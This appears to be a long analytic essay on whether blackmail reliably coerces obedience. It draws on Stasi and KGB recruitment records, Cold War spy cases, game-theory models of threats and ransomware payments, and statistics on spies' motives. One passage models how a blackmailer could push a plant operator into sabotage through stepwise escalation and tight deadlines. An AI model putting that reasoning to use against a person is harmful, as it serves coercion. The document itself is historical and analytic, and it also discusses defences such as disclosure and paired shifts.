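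The regulations were more explicit, directing officers to exploit situations in a person's life that the Stasi knew about but the public, his employer and his relatives did not, and whose exposure could badly damage his career or social standing. These included crimes, tax evasion, embezzlement and "serious moral" affairs. Sometimes officers arranged the situation themselves, until the target reached the necessary "level of dependency." In the 1950s and 1960s, officers also used people's conduct under the Nazis to pressure them.

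The HV A also saw such material as a way to keep paid agents loyal. Its 1959 regulations noted that agents who worked for money could "change sides for more money," so officers were to acquire what Müller-Enbergs translates as "fist-security," meaning information they could use for blackmail if needed. They were also to give the agent political training, so that he would have a reason to stay besides pay and fear.

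The reasoning is easy to put in figures. Suppose the Stasi pays an agent 1,000 marks a month and a Western service offers him 1,500. An agent who cares only about money will leave. If the Stasi can prove something that would cost him his marriage or his freedom, the other side must offer enough to make up for that loss as well. In general, the agent stays as long as

pay from the Stasi > rival's offer − harm from exposure.

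The larger the harm, the less the Stasi has to pay. Without any hold on him it would have to match every rival bid.

A threat has to do much less to keep a paid agent from leaving than to recruit someone. To recruit, it must make an unwilling person carry out a series of risky acts. A paid agent is already willing to carry out those acts, so the threat only has to stop him from quitting. Officers may never need to voice it, because an agent who has photographed documents for the Stasi can work out for himself what its files contain about him.

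A Western service could promise not to prosecute an agent whom the Stasi was blackmailing, or could use him against the Stasi while he appeared to stay loyal. The service could do less to keep photographs from reaching his wife.

When the HV A tried to turn another service's agents, which it called *Überwerbung* (roughly "recruiting across"), it combined recruitment with fist-security. Officers examined the candidate closely to find or create ties to the HV A that would ruin him if they became known, so that he would have no "real alternative." They spelled out what would happen if he refused. If he showed willingness, they asked him for information that they could check. This tested his honesty and added to the fist-security, because he had now betrayed his own service.

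The Stasi came to rely on compromising material less. A 1973 study at its own law school found that in the 1950s and 1960s such material had ranked almost as high as political conviction in practical work, and that it later gave way to material gain. By the HV A's 1979 regulations it had faded into the background. (The share of agents recruited this way is a separate and much-disputed question.)

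This decline counts against the view that blackmail reliably secures obedience, since a service with that much experience would have had little reason to give up a dependable tool. But the Stasi may have had fewer ruinous secrets to use, since many people with a Nazi past were retiring by the 1970s and West Germany stopped punishing sex between adult men in 1969. The Stasi may also have found that informers worked better for money. The study supports the idea that money was the stronger motive, but it came from an institution that preferred not to think of its informers as victims.

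### Vassall, Scarbeck and Redl

The blackmail of John Vassall came close to a full success. He was a clerk in the naval attaché's office at the British embassy in Moscow, and he was gay at a time when sex between men was a crime in both Britain and the Soviet Union. Men working for the KGB befriended him, got him drunk at a party and photographed him with several other men. In 1955 officers confronted him with the pictures and asked for embassy papers.

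John Vassall supplied the documents his Soviet blackmailers wanted, and he continued after returning to London in 1956, where he worked at the Admiralty and had access to secret documents on naval equipment. He spied for about seven years and never told British security. Police arrested him in September 1962 after a Soviet defector's information pointed to a spy in the Admiralty. He served ten years of an eighteen-year sentence. The scandal also led to a government minister losing his post, which Neale considers unjust.

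The KGB paid Vassall as well as threatening him. He rented a flat in Dolphin Square, a fashionable address in central London, and lived far beyond a clerk's salary. The judge who sentenced him named greed as one of his main reasons. The photographs surely explain why he started. By the time he was in London, he also had an income to lose and a much graver crime to hide than the original one. The KGB had moved him from working out of fear to working for pay, as its instructors later recommended.

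Polish security's blackmail of Irvin Scarbeck, a married diplomat at the US embassy in Warsaw, worked for a few months. He was having an affair with a young Polish woman, Urszula Discher, and around the end of 1960 Polish security men photographed the two in bed. They threatened to expose him and imprison her. He gave them classified information from the embassy, and they let Discher leave for West Germany. He confessed when American investigators questioned him in June 1961. A jury convicted him that autumn, and the judge sentenced him to thirty years, which a later ruling cut to ten.

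Scarbeck's motives were mixed in a different way. He seems to have been protecting Discher at least as much as himself, and he got something he wanted in return, her exit from Poland. Reporting the photographs to his ambassador could have spared him the worst consequences, but it would have left her in Warsaw.

The third case has had the most influence but has the weakest evidence of blackmail. Alfred Redl ran counterintelligence for the Austro-Hungarian army before the First World War while selling its secrets to Russia, including war plans and the identities of agents. In May 1913, officials watching the mail in Vienna traced envelopes of cash to him. Fellow officers left him alone with a pistol, and he shot himself. A story then spread that the Russians had discovered he was gay and had blackmailed him. In 1950 a US Senate committee cited Redl as its example in arguing that gay officials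 were a security risk.

Historians dispute that story. Nobody questioned Redl at any length before he died, and the army tried to hush the affair up. The evidence that he spied for money is much stronger. The Russians paid him many times his salary, and he spent it on cars, property and support for a young officer. He may well have offered his services himself. His homosexuality gave the Russians something to use against him, but that does not show that they used it. If they held it in reserve, it would have been an early version of fist-security.

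### How much the threat did on its own

None of the three cases clearly shows a person obeying for years because of a threat alone. Vassall was also paid, Scarbeck was involved with Discher, and Redl may not have been threatened at all. All three supplied documents, and coerced sabotage is even rarer in the record.

Neale's account of Irmgard Schmidt, an East German graduate student, comes closer to showing sustained obedience under pressure, although the pressure wasn't blackmail. The Soviets promised that her fiancé, a political prisoner, would get better treatment if she cooperated. They trained her for three months and sent her to West Berlin with money for clothes and jewelry. There she became the mistress of Patrick Hayes, an American Air Force colonel, who found her a secretarial job in his intelligence unit. When her interest in papers outside her work got her dismissed, he found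 her another job at Tempelhof air base. She sent information to the Soviets for almost a year, until the authorities caught her trying to leave West Berlin with classified documents. She received five years in prison.

Schmidt could have gone to the Americans at any time, and they could have protected her. But they could do nothing for a man in an East German prison, so the threat remained effective after she left Soviet-controlled territory. Confessing can weaken a blackmailer's hold, but it would not have helped her. Scarbeck's case suggests that the strongest threats combine the victim's own disgrace with harm to someone else.

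A Stasi survey gives a rough idea of how often threats were what led people to cooperate. In a 1967 dissertation for the ministry, discussed by Müller-Enbergs, Hempel asked informers in the Potsdam region why they had agreed to work with it. Among those recruited with compromising material, 54 percent named threats and blackmail as the main reason. The rest gave some other reason, even though officers had shown them such material or implied that they had it. As the collaboration went on, informers in general mentioned threats less and political duty more.

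The survey's results are open to some doubt because Hempel didn't report how many people took part, and informers answering the secret police had good reason to claim loyalty rather than fear. The true share who acted from fear was probably higher than 54 percent. The informers also lived in East Germany, which they could not leave, and had no one to complain to. Still, the shift away from fear is consistent with the KGB's practice of giving agents another reason to cooperate, and with Vassall's case.

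KGB training material from the 1980s puts more weight on resentment than on compromising secrets. The Daily Beast's *Here's How the KGB Knew You'd Be a Traitor* quotes a 1986 manual in which instructors judged employees aged 36 to 45 in low-ranking jobs to be the most vulnerable, because they had debts, family problems and grievances against their bosses. The instructors thought people under 35 were ambitious and keen to prove their loyalty. The quoted passages concern openness to "new offers" and don't mention blackmail, so they don't show how well threats work. But the typical Navy sextortion victim was between 19 and 26, an age group the KGB expected to be less open to offers. A foreign service that copied the scammers would be targeting people it had few other ways to tempt, so it would be harder to get them to keep cooperating for money or conviction rather than out of fear.

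Soviet and Polish officers also had advantages over a stranger on the internet. In Moscow and Warsaw they worked for the same state as the police and courts, so they could threaten prison as well as embarrassment. They met their recruits in person, sometimes for years. The 1989 manual describes how officers on Soviet soil could watch a recruit's mood before and after each conversation, and put more pressure on him if he hesitated. An extortionist abroad can do little more than release a video. The South Carolina inmates pretended to be police officers to make their threats more frightening, but this stopped working once the victim spoke to a real officer.

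## The view that blackmail brings panic, silence or confession

An extortionist abroad has to frighten his victim and also persuade him that obeying will keep the video private. But he can't prove that he has deleted the file or that he won't make another demand. People who doubt that blackmail gives much control over anyone usually begin with this problem. A victim who expects exposure whatever he does has little reason to obey, and may as well refuse or tell someone.

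### Why a blackmailer can't promise silence

The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) described the general problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, writing mostly about nuclear deterrence. He argued that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if the enemy can count on being spared for complying. An enemy who expects an attack either way may decide to strike first.

Schelling thought that a deal needed a binding promise wherever it left someone an incentive to cheat, and that such promises were often hard to make. He noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations, because people will only lend to a company if a court can make it keep its promises. Courts will not enforce a blackmailer's promises.

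In one of Schelling's examples, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner but fears being informed on, so both look for a way to guarantee the prisoner's silence. The prisoner can confess something shameful to the kidnapper or, if he has nothing to confess, do something shameful in front of him. To guarantee the blackmailer's silence, a sextortion victim would need a similar secret from the blackmailer, and a stranger using a false name has no reason to give one.

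Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, analyzed threats by a blackmailer who can't commit to publishing if the victim refuses or to keeping quiet if the victim pays. They assumed he can carry out the threat only once. If publishing would leave him worse off, the threat earns him nothing. If he would gain from publishing, out of spite or because a newspaper would pay him, the result depends on whether there is a last round of demands.

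Suppose the blackmailer and the victim both know which demand will be the last. After the final payment the blackmailer can expect nothing more, so he publishes. The victim foresees this and refuses to make that payment. The blackmailer then has nothing to wait for in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first demand. The victim never pays, and the blackmailer carries out the threat.

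If the demands have no last round, the victim can keep paying indefinitely, because the blackmailer will hold back as long as he expects future payments to be worth more than publishing. Suppose publishing is worth 10 to the blackmailer and costs the victim 100, and both value a payment next month at nine-tenths of one today. After collecting a monthly payment of *p*, the blackmailer expects future payments worth 0.9*p* + 0.81*p* + … = 9*p*. He keeps quiet if that exceeds 10, so *p* must be more than about 1.1. Paying forever costs the victim 10*p*, which is less than 100 if *p* is below 10. Any monthly payment between those limits can keep the arrangement going.

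This fits demands for money better than demands for sabotage. An operator who closes a valve for a blackmailer will probably lose his access in the investigation that follows, after which the blackmailer can get nothing more from him. An operator who realizes this would not expect obedience to protect him. The blackmailer might still keep quiet, because publishing the video could lead investigators to him.

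In Shavell and Spier's model, the South Carolina prisoners' threat to call the police should have earned them nothing, because carrying it out would have hurt the prisoners. It worked because the victims thought it came from an angry father.

Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, said that threats are usually implausible because carrying them out would leave the blackmailer worse off. A blackmailer can make a threat more believable by committing himself irrevocably to carrying it out, by arranging to forfeit something if he doesn't, by leaving the victim unsure what a rational blackmailer would do, or by appearing irrational. These tactics make it easier to believe that he will publish if the victim refuses, but they don't show that he will keep quiet if the victim obeys. A blackmailer who seems irrational is presumably harder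 to trust.

### Paying for silence in ransomware cases

Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a company's data and demand payment, have had more chance than sextortionists to solve this problem. They use the same brand name for many attacks, so a gang that breaks its word should find later victims less willing to pay. In the bargaining model of *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025), a reputation system run by an insurer or an online forum can partly make up for the missing trust.

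LockBit, one of the largest gangs, tried to look trustworthy. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, it apologized, unlocked the hospital's data for free, and announced that it had expelled the attacker for breaking its rules. But the attacker stayed, built 127 attacks and negotiated with 50 victims, according to *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, by Britain's National Crime Agency. Investigators also found that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after a victim paid.

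PowerSchool, whose software holds student records for many American schools, had a similar experience. It learned of a hack in December 2024, paid the attacker to delete the data, and told its clients that it had seen the data deleted (Dissent, 2025, *PowerSchool paid a hacker's extortion demand*). By the following May, someone was extorting the school districts. Langreo and Prothero (2025), in *PowerSchool Paid a Hacker's Ransom. Now Cyber Criminals Are Threatening Schools*, reported only a couple of such cases at that point, but the payment had evidently not protected the company's clients.

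Paying may not keep an attack out of the news. The researcher Max Smeets compared press coverage of 100 companies that paid LockBit with coverage of 100 that refused, and found that the companies that paid were more likely to be written about, according to Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect*. Companies that pay may be larger or worse hit, so the payment may not have caused the publicity.

A sextortionist with a throwaway account has less reputation to protect than LockBit did. But he may also have less use for the material once he has moved on. Nobody has good figures on how often sextortionists publish after a victim pays.

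### The victim's choice in numbers

A small model makes it easier to see which of the victim's beliefs matter. The numbers are invented. Suppose that exposure would cost the victim 100, counting shame, family and career together. Telling his command or employer would cost 40, which includes any remaining chance that the blackmailer publishes out of spite. If he obeys, the secret still gets out 30 percent of the time. His costs are then:

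- obeying: the cost of the act + 0.3 × 100
- telling: 40
- ignoring the threat: 100 × the chance that the blackmailer carries it out

The table starts from these figures, with a blackmailer who is certain to publish if ignored, and then changes them.

| Demand | What the victim believes | Obey | Tell | Ignore | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment costing 5 | starting figures | 35 | 40 | 100 | pay |
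| Payment costing 5 | secret gets out half the time after paying | 55 | 40 | 100 | tell |
| Payment costing 5 | 4% chance that the blackmailer publishes | at least 5 | 40 | 4 | ignore |
| Sabotage costing 60 | starting figures | 90 | 40 | 100 | tell |
| Sabotage costing 60 | blackmailer is sure to keep his word | 60 | 40 | 100 | tell |
| Sabotage costing 60 | telling costs 95 | 90 | 95 | 100 | sabotage |
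| Sabotage costing 75 | telling costs 110 | 105 | 110 | 100 | accept exposure |

The victim only narrowly prefers to pay the small demand, and his choice depends heavily on how reliable he thinks the blackmailer is. He would tell if he thought the secret had more than a 35 percent chance of getting out after he paid.

Further demands also change the result. Two payments bring the cost of obeying to 40, the same as telling, and three bring it to 45, so a victim who foresaw three demands would tell at the start. But if he considers only the latest demand, he compares 35 with 40 every time, because the money he has already sent is gone. He can keep paying until his savings run out. According to Brading, extortionists told airmen who had paid that the money wasn't enough or that they had sent it too slowly.

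The blackmailer's unreliability matters much less to the sabotage result. Even if the operator in the model trusts the blackmailer completely, he loses 60 by committing sabotage and 40 by telling, so he tells. Doubt about the blackmailer's word adds a margin, because the operator would then choose sabotage only if he lost more than 90 by telling, rather than more than 60.

If the operator rates the harm from telling at 95 and from sabotage at 90, he commits the sabotage. This is the weak point in the case against blackmail, because his belief about telling doesn't have to be true. The South Carolina prisoners' victims greatly overestimated the harm from telling. A victim who never thinks of telling anyone also commits the sabotage, because he compares it only with exposure, at 100. Rules about security clearances and reporting therefore matter mainly because they affect what people expect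 to happen to them if they tell.

Setting the operator's loss from sabotage at only 60 favored the blackmailer. It means the operator would rather damage his plant than let his family see the video, if he could be sure of silence. If he thinks he may kill a colleague and will probably go to prison, his loss from sabotage is more than 100, and the threat of revealing a secret worth 100 will not make him do it.

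A patient blackmailer might still get a victim to commit sabotage by increasing the harm the victim would suffer from telling, one step at a time, as KGB instructors taught. Suppose his first request does the victim 5 units of harm, and complying raises the harm from telling from 40 to 70. He then asks for a document that would do the victim 30 units of harm to hand over. Obeying would do 60 in total, which is less than telling, so the victim complies, and the harm from telling rises to 95. Sabotage would now harm the victim less than telling. This takes time, and it fails if the victim looks far enough ahead.

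Ignoring the threat makes sense if it is probably a bluff. If exposure is a loss of 100 to the target and payment a loss of 5, then at a 4 percent chance of exposure, ignoring the threat has an expected loss of 4, less than the payment. When the chance is higher, paying is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of exposure by more than five percentage points. A bluffer has even less leverage when he demands more. If he demands sabotage, a loss of 60 to the target, ignoring him is better whenever the chance of exposure is below 60 percent, even if he would keep his word.

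Most scammers gain nothing by publishing, but an intelligence service may gain a lot. In August 1965 someone sent a handbill with photographs of Anthony Courtney, a British Conservative MP and retired naval officer, to the press, his wife, and his political friends and enemies. Within a year he had lost his wife, his seat and most of his business, according to the CIA's *Sailor in a Russian Frame*, a review of his memoir that attributes the operation to Soviet intelligence. The Soviets could benefit from the photographs even if Courtney never obeyed them, so ignoring them would have been risky.

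### Three people who told

The junior sailor in Myers who refused to pay $150 chose to talk to his supervisor because the two got along and the man seemed rugged enough to know what to do. He then reported it up his chain of command and to NCIS, and within a week he had met an agent and handed over the saved messages. The scammer contacted him once more, got no reply, and did not try again. NCIS notified the sailor's command in writing, but his leaders never raised the matter with him.

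He did worry that the video would appear online, and he searched for it several times without finding anything. His case was an easy one because he had little on social media that the scammer could use. NCIS, which was trying to encourage others to come forward, also chose him for the reporter. The case shows that coming forward can have few bad consequences, but it doesn't show that this is typical.

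Joseph Alsop, an American columnist published in more than 250 newspapers, had much more to lose. He was a fierce anti-communist and secretly gay. While he was visiting Moscow in February 1957, the KGB photographed him in a hotel room with a man working for the agency. KGB officers then confronted him with the pictures and urged him to become an agent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Tried to Blackmail U.S. Journalist, Book Says* (1994). Former CIA director Richard Helms confirmed this account to the newspaper.

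On March 27, 1957, CIA director Allen Dulles (1957) sent the FBI a memorandum about the incident. The released copy omits Alsop's name, but the dates and circumstances match. The KGB men held long political conversations with him in Moscow and Leningrad, based largely on his own articles. They alluded to the Lubyanka, the KGB's headquarters and prison, and to the fact that homosexuality was a crime. They asked him for nothing classified, though he feared they would later. He signed nothing despite their efforts, wrote a long account as a safeguard, and left the country a day late.

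Alsop did not confess immediately. Winthrop, in *My Uncle's "Kompromat"*, writes that Alsop "played the game out further to see where it would lead" before turning to two friends, Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, and Frank Wisner, who ran the CIA's covert operations. Both advised him to write a full account in the hope of weakening the threat, as The New Republic's *Ben Bradlee and the Powerful Cold War Georgetown Set* also reports.

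Alsop's confession kept the KGB from recruiting him, and he went on writing against the Soviet Union. But the nine-page document gave officials in Washington something to use against him. He often criticized the Eisenhower administration, and J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, made sure its senior members saw the confession. Winthrop, Alsop's niece, writes that Eisenhower's press secretary threatened to take away Alsop's press pass, and that officials discussed using the confession to soften his columns. Eric Alterman, in *Reveals that he had evidence Joe Alsop was blackmailed*, describes six documents, signed by the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, about using the confession for blackmail.

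Alsop did not soften his columns, but he never went back to the Soviet Union. The political strain spread to his brother Stewart, who wrote the column with him, and the two ended their partnership in 1958. In 1970 someone mailed the photographs from Hoboken, New Jersey, to several of his enemies and some of his friends, with an unsigned letter in which the sender claimed that Israeli intelligence had taken them. The Los Angeles Times attributes the mailing to the KGB. The story stayed out of the press until after Alsop died in 1989.

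By confessing, Alsop therefore lost privacy and some safety from his own government, and he worried for years. He kept his career and his freedom, but he had unusual help from a friend who ran covert operations for his government. John Vassall, the British embassy clerk whom the KGB had photographed in the same city about two years earlier, had no such friend. Alsop may have judged correctly that the CIA would protect him, whereas a clerk who confessed to a crime could expect dismissal at best.

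Sir Geoffrey Harrison, the British ambassador in Moscow from 1965, had a short affair with a Russian chambermaid at his embassy. When he realized that the KGB had set him up, he told his superiors in London, who recalled him at once. This was two days after Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968, according to UPI's *British diplomat reveals he was involved in KGB sex trap* (1981). Most people assumed he had come home because of the invasion, and the Foreign Office never gave a public reason.

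Official papers support the connection between the affair and the recall. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's archive entry for *No.10 Duty Clerk minute to Clive Whitmore*, a 1981 Downing Street file, attributes his withdrawal to "KGB compromise." Hansard (1981), the record of Parliament, shows that in April 1981 an MP asked what inquiries had been made after classified information about the recall was leaked to a journalist. The circumstances were evidently still secret nearly thirteen years after the recall.

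Harrison, a married man with four children, lost his post as soon as he confessed, though he was about sixty and near the end of a diplomat's usual career. The government kept the matter private until the press took it up, and he told the story himself to the Sunday Times in February 1981. UPI doesn't report that the KGB had asked him for anything, so he may have told London before any demand arrived. If so, his case is evidence that people will confess to prevent a threat, not that they will confess after receiving one.

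Disclosure and panic can also go together. Bill Morrison, an Australian diplomat in Moscow, was visiting a Russian friend when KGB officers burst in. They said that unless he cooperated, the Soviet press would announce his expulsion the next day for selling used clothing to his maid. His colleague Gregory Clark recalls in *Life Story* finding him "badly-shaken" in the embassy's secure room, where he had told the ambassador everything. The threat was mild compared with the one Alsop faced. Morrison later became Australia's defense minister.

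Such cases are probably a biased sample. Ambassadors and famous columnists leave papers and give interviews. A clerk who told his security officer and quietly went home may not appear in any public record, and one who obeyed for a year and was never caught does not appear either. The cases are good evidence that disclosure can end a blackmailer's hold, even when the secret is serious, but they don't show how often this happens.

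### What fear and shame do to careful work

Experiments on fear provide only indirect evidence about blackmail, since no researcher can threaten volunteers with ruin. In 1908 the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose between two boxes by shocking them for mistakes. Stronger shocks made the mice learn faster when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but moderate shocks worked best when the boxes were hard to tell apart. Studies of people under stress have found a roughly similar pattern. Intense fear tends to narrow attention to the threat and make it harder to keep several steps in mind, but it impairs well-practiced actions less.

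Sending $500 takes a few minutes and little thought, so panic may help the extortionist. A covert act at a guarded site is usually harder, because the operator must find the right moment, invent a reason for being there, and answer a colleague's question without giving himself away. Fear is likely to make him worse at all of this. But an operator who has turned the same valve hundreds of times could probably turn it while terrified.

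Shame seems to affect people's thoughts more than their ability to keep a secret. The psychologist Michael Slepian, who has surveyed thousands of people about their secrets, found that they caught themselves thinking about a secret more often than they hid it from someone. People who felt ashamed of a secret thought about it more. That would distract a blackmailed operator at work, but many of the people surveyed had told nobody their secret.

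A victim's silence does not clearly help or hurt the blackmailer. Embarrassment keeps victims from reporting, as the OSI agent in Brading said, and some pay in the hope that the problem will go away. A frightened man who tells no one may ignore the next message or obey it. Vassall's long career as a spy suggests that a frightened person can still work carefully, though he was also being paid.

### When the victim doesn't calculate

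People who think blackmail is powerful can answer that panicked people don't weigh consequences, and that shame can make telling someone feel worse than committing any crime. Brading offers strong evidence for part of this, reporting that investigators have linked sextortion to at least 36 suicides in the United States since 2021. For people who would rather die than let their families know, disclosure is worse than any number in the table implies, and a blackmailer who reached someone in that state could perhaps get him to do something terrible.

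But those deaths also ended the blackmailers' control. Schelling defended the assumption of rational behavior as a starting point for theory rather than a description of people, and he noted that irrational people can go wrong in many ways, such as having inconsistent aims, miscalculating or failing to take in a message. He also observed that threats often can't control madmen or small children, and that an opponent needs some tolerable way out if he is not to "react like a trapped lion." A panicking victim may pay, block the account, confess to his mother or hurt himself, all within one evening. He is harder to predict because he isn't calculating, which is a serious problem for a blackmailer who needs a particular valve closed at a particular time.

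Panic helps a blackmailer most when he wants something simple done immediately. If an operator on shift gets the video and a fifteen-minute deadline, he may see only two choices, obeying or letting his family watch it. In the model, he compares 90 with 100 and obeys. The blackmailer would have to catch him at the right moment, with access to the right equipment, and keep him from talking to anyone until the task was done.

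Coercing an operator is much harder when a colleague works the same shift. Schelling noted in passing that assigning watchmen in random pairs protects them from threats and makes them harder to bribe. The partner might notice that something was wrong, and the operator could truthfully tell the blackmailer that he could not act alone.

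## How many spies were recruited by blackmail

Cases such as Vassall's and Alsop's show that blackmail can succeed or fail, but not how often it turns someone into a spy. Several institutions have estimated the share of spies who acted under threat, and their figures range from less than 1 percent to 70 percent or more, mainly because they counted different people and relied on different witnesses to explain why those people spied.

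### Americans who spied after 1947

The fullest American count comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the Defense Department set up in 1986 after learning that the Navy radioman John Walker had been betraying secrets for about twenty years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyzes the 209 people in the center's database, grouped by when they began spying.

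| Began spying | People | Coercion the sole or main motive | Coercion a motive of any strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 5 (7%) | 7 (10%) |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 0 | 2 (3%) |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 0 | 2 (3%) |

Coercion played some part for 11 of the 209, or about 5 percent. Money was a motive for 41 percent of the earliest group, 45 percent of the middle group and 28 percent of the latest group.

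The database covers American citizens who spied or tried to. Some have no espionage conviction because they defected, killed themselves, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. The database excludes foreigners such as Vassall. It also excludes cases where blackmail failed outright because the person threatened went to a security officer without attempting to pass information, since inclusion requires evidence of actual, attempted or intended espionage.

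Coders took the spies' motives mostly from newspapers, biographies and other published accounts, which Herbig describes as often deliberately vague about counterintelligence. If prosecutors struck a plea bargain to keep counterintelligence details out of court, the database could easily list a blackmailed spy as having spied for money.

The two zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because many of these people volunteered rather than being recruited. In the latest group of 67, about 60 percent volunteered, family or friends recruited some of the rest, and foreign intelligence services recruited only about 16. If those services had blackmailed one in ten of the Americans they recruited, a group of 16 would still include no such case almost a fifth of the time. Coercion was a lesser motive for two people in the latest group. If both were among the 16, it played some part in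 one in eight of those recruitments.

The latest group also includes more people who weren't spies in the traditional sense, such as leakers and violators of export controls. Traditional espionage, meaning passing controlled national security information to a foreign government, fell from about 95 percent of cases before 1990 to 78 percent afterward. Most leaks would not have involved a foreign blackmailer, so counting leakers lowers the share of coerced spies even if blackmail is no less effective.

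Herbig's figures offer little support for the 1950 Senate report's argument, which cited Redl, that gay officials were a security risk. Among the spies whose sexual orientation the coders could establish, 4 of 61 in the earliest group and 7 of 173 overall were gay. But the government was dismissing gay employees for much of this period, so few were left in sensitive jobs for a foreign service to approach.

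The database stops in 2015, so the table omits at least one later conviction that belongs in it. Peter Debbins, a former Army Special Forces officer, was sentenced in 2021 to more than fifteen years for conspiring with Russian military intelligence from 1996 to 2011. He told the court that the Russians had threatened to reveal his attraction to men. Prosecutors stressed his sympathy for Russia and his bitterness toward the Army. Counting his claim would raise the number of spies in the latest group with coercion as a motive, however weak, from two to three, but he made the claim while hoping for a shorter sentence.

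Other recent cases involved money or affection. Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst sentenced in 2025, sold documents for about $42,000, and Jinchao Wei, a sailor convicted that year of spying for China, took more than $12,000. The retired officer whom Slayton describes thought he was writing to a woman who loved him. These cases fit the pattern after 1980, but a few well-publicized prosecutions cannot replace a count.

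### What the Stasi's informants said

East Germany's Stasi asked informants still working for it why they had agreed to inform, which no American agency is known to have done. For the 1967 Potsdam survey, Stasi officer Manfred Hempel gave a written questionnaire to what he called a representative selection of the office's informants, and another to the officers who ran them. The informants were all East German citizens and mostly reported on other East Germans. Of these informants, 23.4 percent named "threats and blackmail," in Müller-Enbergs's translation, as a main reason for having agreed, but only 12.6 percent named it as a main reason for continuing.

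Hempel's German label for this answer is broader than the translation. *Druck- und Zwangserlebnisse* means "experiences of pressure and coercion", and the category covered anyone who had felt forced, including people frightened merely because the secret police had asked. One typical statement was "I have no choice, so I'll agree." Another informant couldn't work out why the Stasi had picked him, but assumed it had its reasons and thought it better to say yes.

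Hempel estimated that about 95 percent of the motives in this category did not come from actual pressure. If he was right, the Stasi coerced only 1 or 2 percent of the informants. But he was a Stasi officer deciding what counted as actual pressure, in a dissertation for the Stasi's own law school. He attributed many of these fears to people's misjudgment of the Stasi's work, but an East German who feared that a refusal would harm his career or his children's schooling may have been right.

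Informants could also name several motives. The percentages for the eight categories add up to about 232, so the average person chose more than two. A further 22.1 percent named pressure as a secondary reason, so it played some part for 45.5 percent. Among those recruited with compromising material, 54 percent named pressure as a main reason, but because they could name several, fear may not have been their only or even their chief motive. When Hempel asked the same group whether they had decided freely, 76 percent said yes, compared with about 90 percent of those recruited through political conviction.

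Müller-Enbergs notes that the dissertation never states how many people took part, but its tables allow an estimate. One table gives six percentages for how strongly praise motivated members of the ruling party. These match 30, 47, 44, 28, 41 and 11 people out of 201, and no smaller group would produce all six. The figures for people who belonged to no party fit a group of 148, so the survey must have had at least about 350 respondents. That is enough for the overall figure of 23.4 percent to be fairly precise. The group recruited with compromising material could have been as small as 50, so the 54 percent is less certain.

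A bigger sample would not have made the answers more honest. Hempel recognized that informants might shade their answers in the Stasi's favor, and advised treating the number of unfavorable answers as a minimum and the number of favorable ones as a maximum. He questioned a tenth of the respondents again and found a correlation of 0.94 between the two sets of results, but a person who thinks it safer to hide his resentment will probably hide it both times.

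The survey also left out everyone who had refused or quit. Of the informants who felt they hadn't joined freely, 46.8 percent were willing to continue without reservations, compared with 76.0 percent of the rest. Others who felt coerced had probably quit over the years, so the share of recruits who felt coerced when they joined may well have been higher than 23.4 percent.

Reluctant informants dropping out can't explain the fall to 12.6 percent, because Hempel compared two answers from the same people. Either their feelings had changed or they had found a more comfortable explanation for what they were doing. Hempel acknowledged that he had not been able to investigate the causes.

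### How well the reluctant informants worked

The officers in Hempel's study rated their informants on carrying out tasks, secrecy, honesty, initiative and reliability. Informants who still named pressure as a main reason for working with the Stasi scored clearly below average, and the difference was statistically significant by his test. He concluded that fear helped get people to agree but then damaged their work, and he urged officers to give such informants another motive.

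However, more than four-fifths of informants in both groups produced average results. Among those who felt they hadn't joined freely, 10.4 percent did poor work at the start, compared with 4.2 percent of the others, and 4.1 percent did good work, compared with 13.7 percent. Average work was probably good enough for a service that wanted routine reports on neighbors and colleagues.

The officers who gave these ratings often knew how each informant had been recruited, and those who expected little from coerced informants may have rated them lower. Still, the ratings are consistent with what KGB instructors taught about recruits who worked only because they were threatened.

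### Less than 1 percent or 70 percent

The Stasi's foreign service, the HV A, kept statistics on why its spies had agreed to cooperate. In December 1988, it recorded political conviction as the deciding factor for 60 percent of its active sources in West Germany and West Berlin, material gain for 27 percent and affection for the contact person for 7 percent. It had recruited another 4 percent by pretending to work for someone else. It recorded less than 1 percent as recruited under threat. A glossary published with Hempel's dissertation puts the HV A's informants in West Germany at about 1,550 in 1989, so these would have been fewer than 16 people.

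Müller-Enbergs compares the HV A's figures with very different ones from West German officials. In 1960, the domestic intelligence agency attributed 43 percent of the cases it knew of to threats, 34 percent to personal gain and 14 percent to ideology. Richard Gerken, a former spokesman for the agency, cited official sources that put the share attributed to threats at 70 percent in 1965, with only 3 percent acting from political motives.

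An even higher estimate comes from UFJ (1961), a booklet published in West Berlin by a group of anti-communist lawyers. In it, a man named Gaydies claimed that the Stasi had trapped about 80 percent of its West German collaborators. He described how officers invited a visitor to an evening with plenty of alcohol and an "approachable" woman, then got him to sign a joking dedication on a postcard or a beer mat. The woman later wrote him letters that mentioned these trifles, which could look bad to a wife at home. The method is plausible, but one man was in no position to know how often the Stasi used it across a whole country.

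| People counted | Date | Share attributed to threats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents known to West German authorities | 1960 | 43% | Müller-Enbergs |
| West German collaborators, by one man's estimate | 1961 | about 80% | UFJ |
| East German recruitments, citing official sources | 1965 | 70% | Müller-Enbergs |
| Potsdam informants, on why they joined | 1967 | 23.4% | Hempel |
| Active HV A sources in West Germany | 1988 | less than 1% | Müller-Enbergs |

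The West German figures describe exposed agents. Those facing trial had good reason to say that the Stasi had forced them, since a court would treat a victim of coercion more leniently than someone who had spied out of conviction or for money. Officials also had reasons to accept this explanation, because it suggested that hardly any West Germans spied for East Germany by choice.

Coerced agents were also probably easier to catch. In Potsdam, informants who felt pressured were worse at secrecy, and an agent who resents his handlers is more likely to turn himself in.

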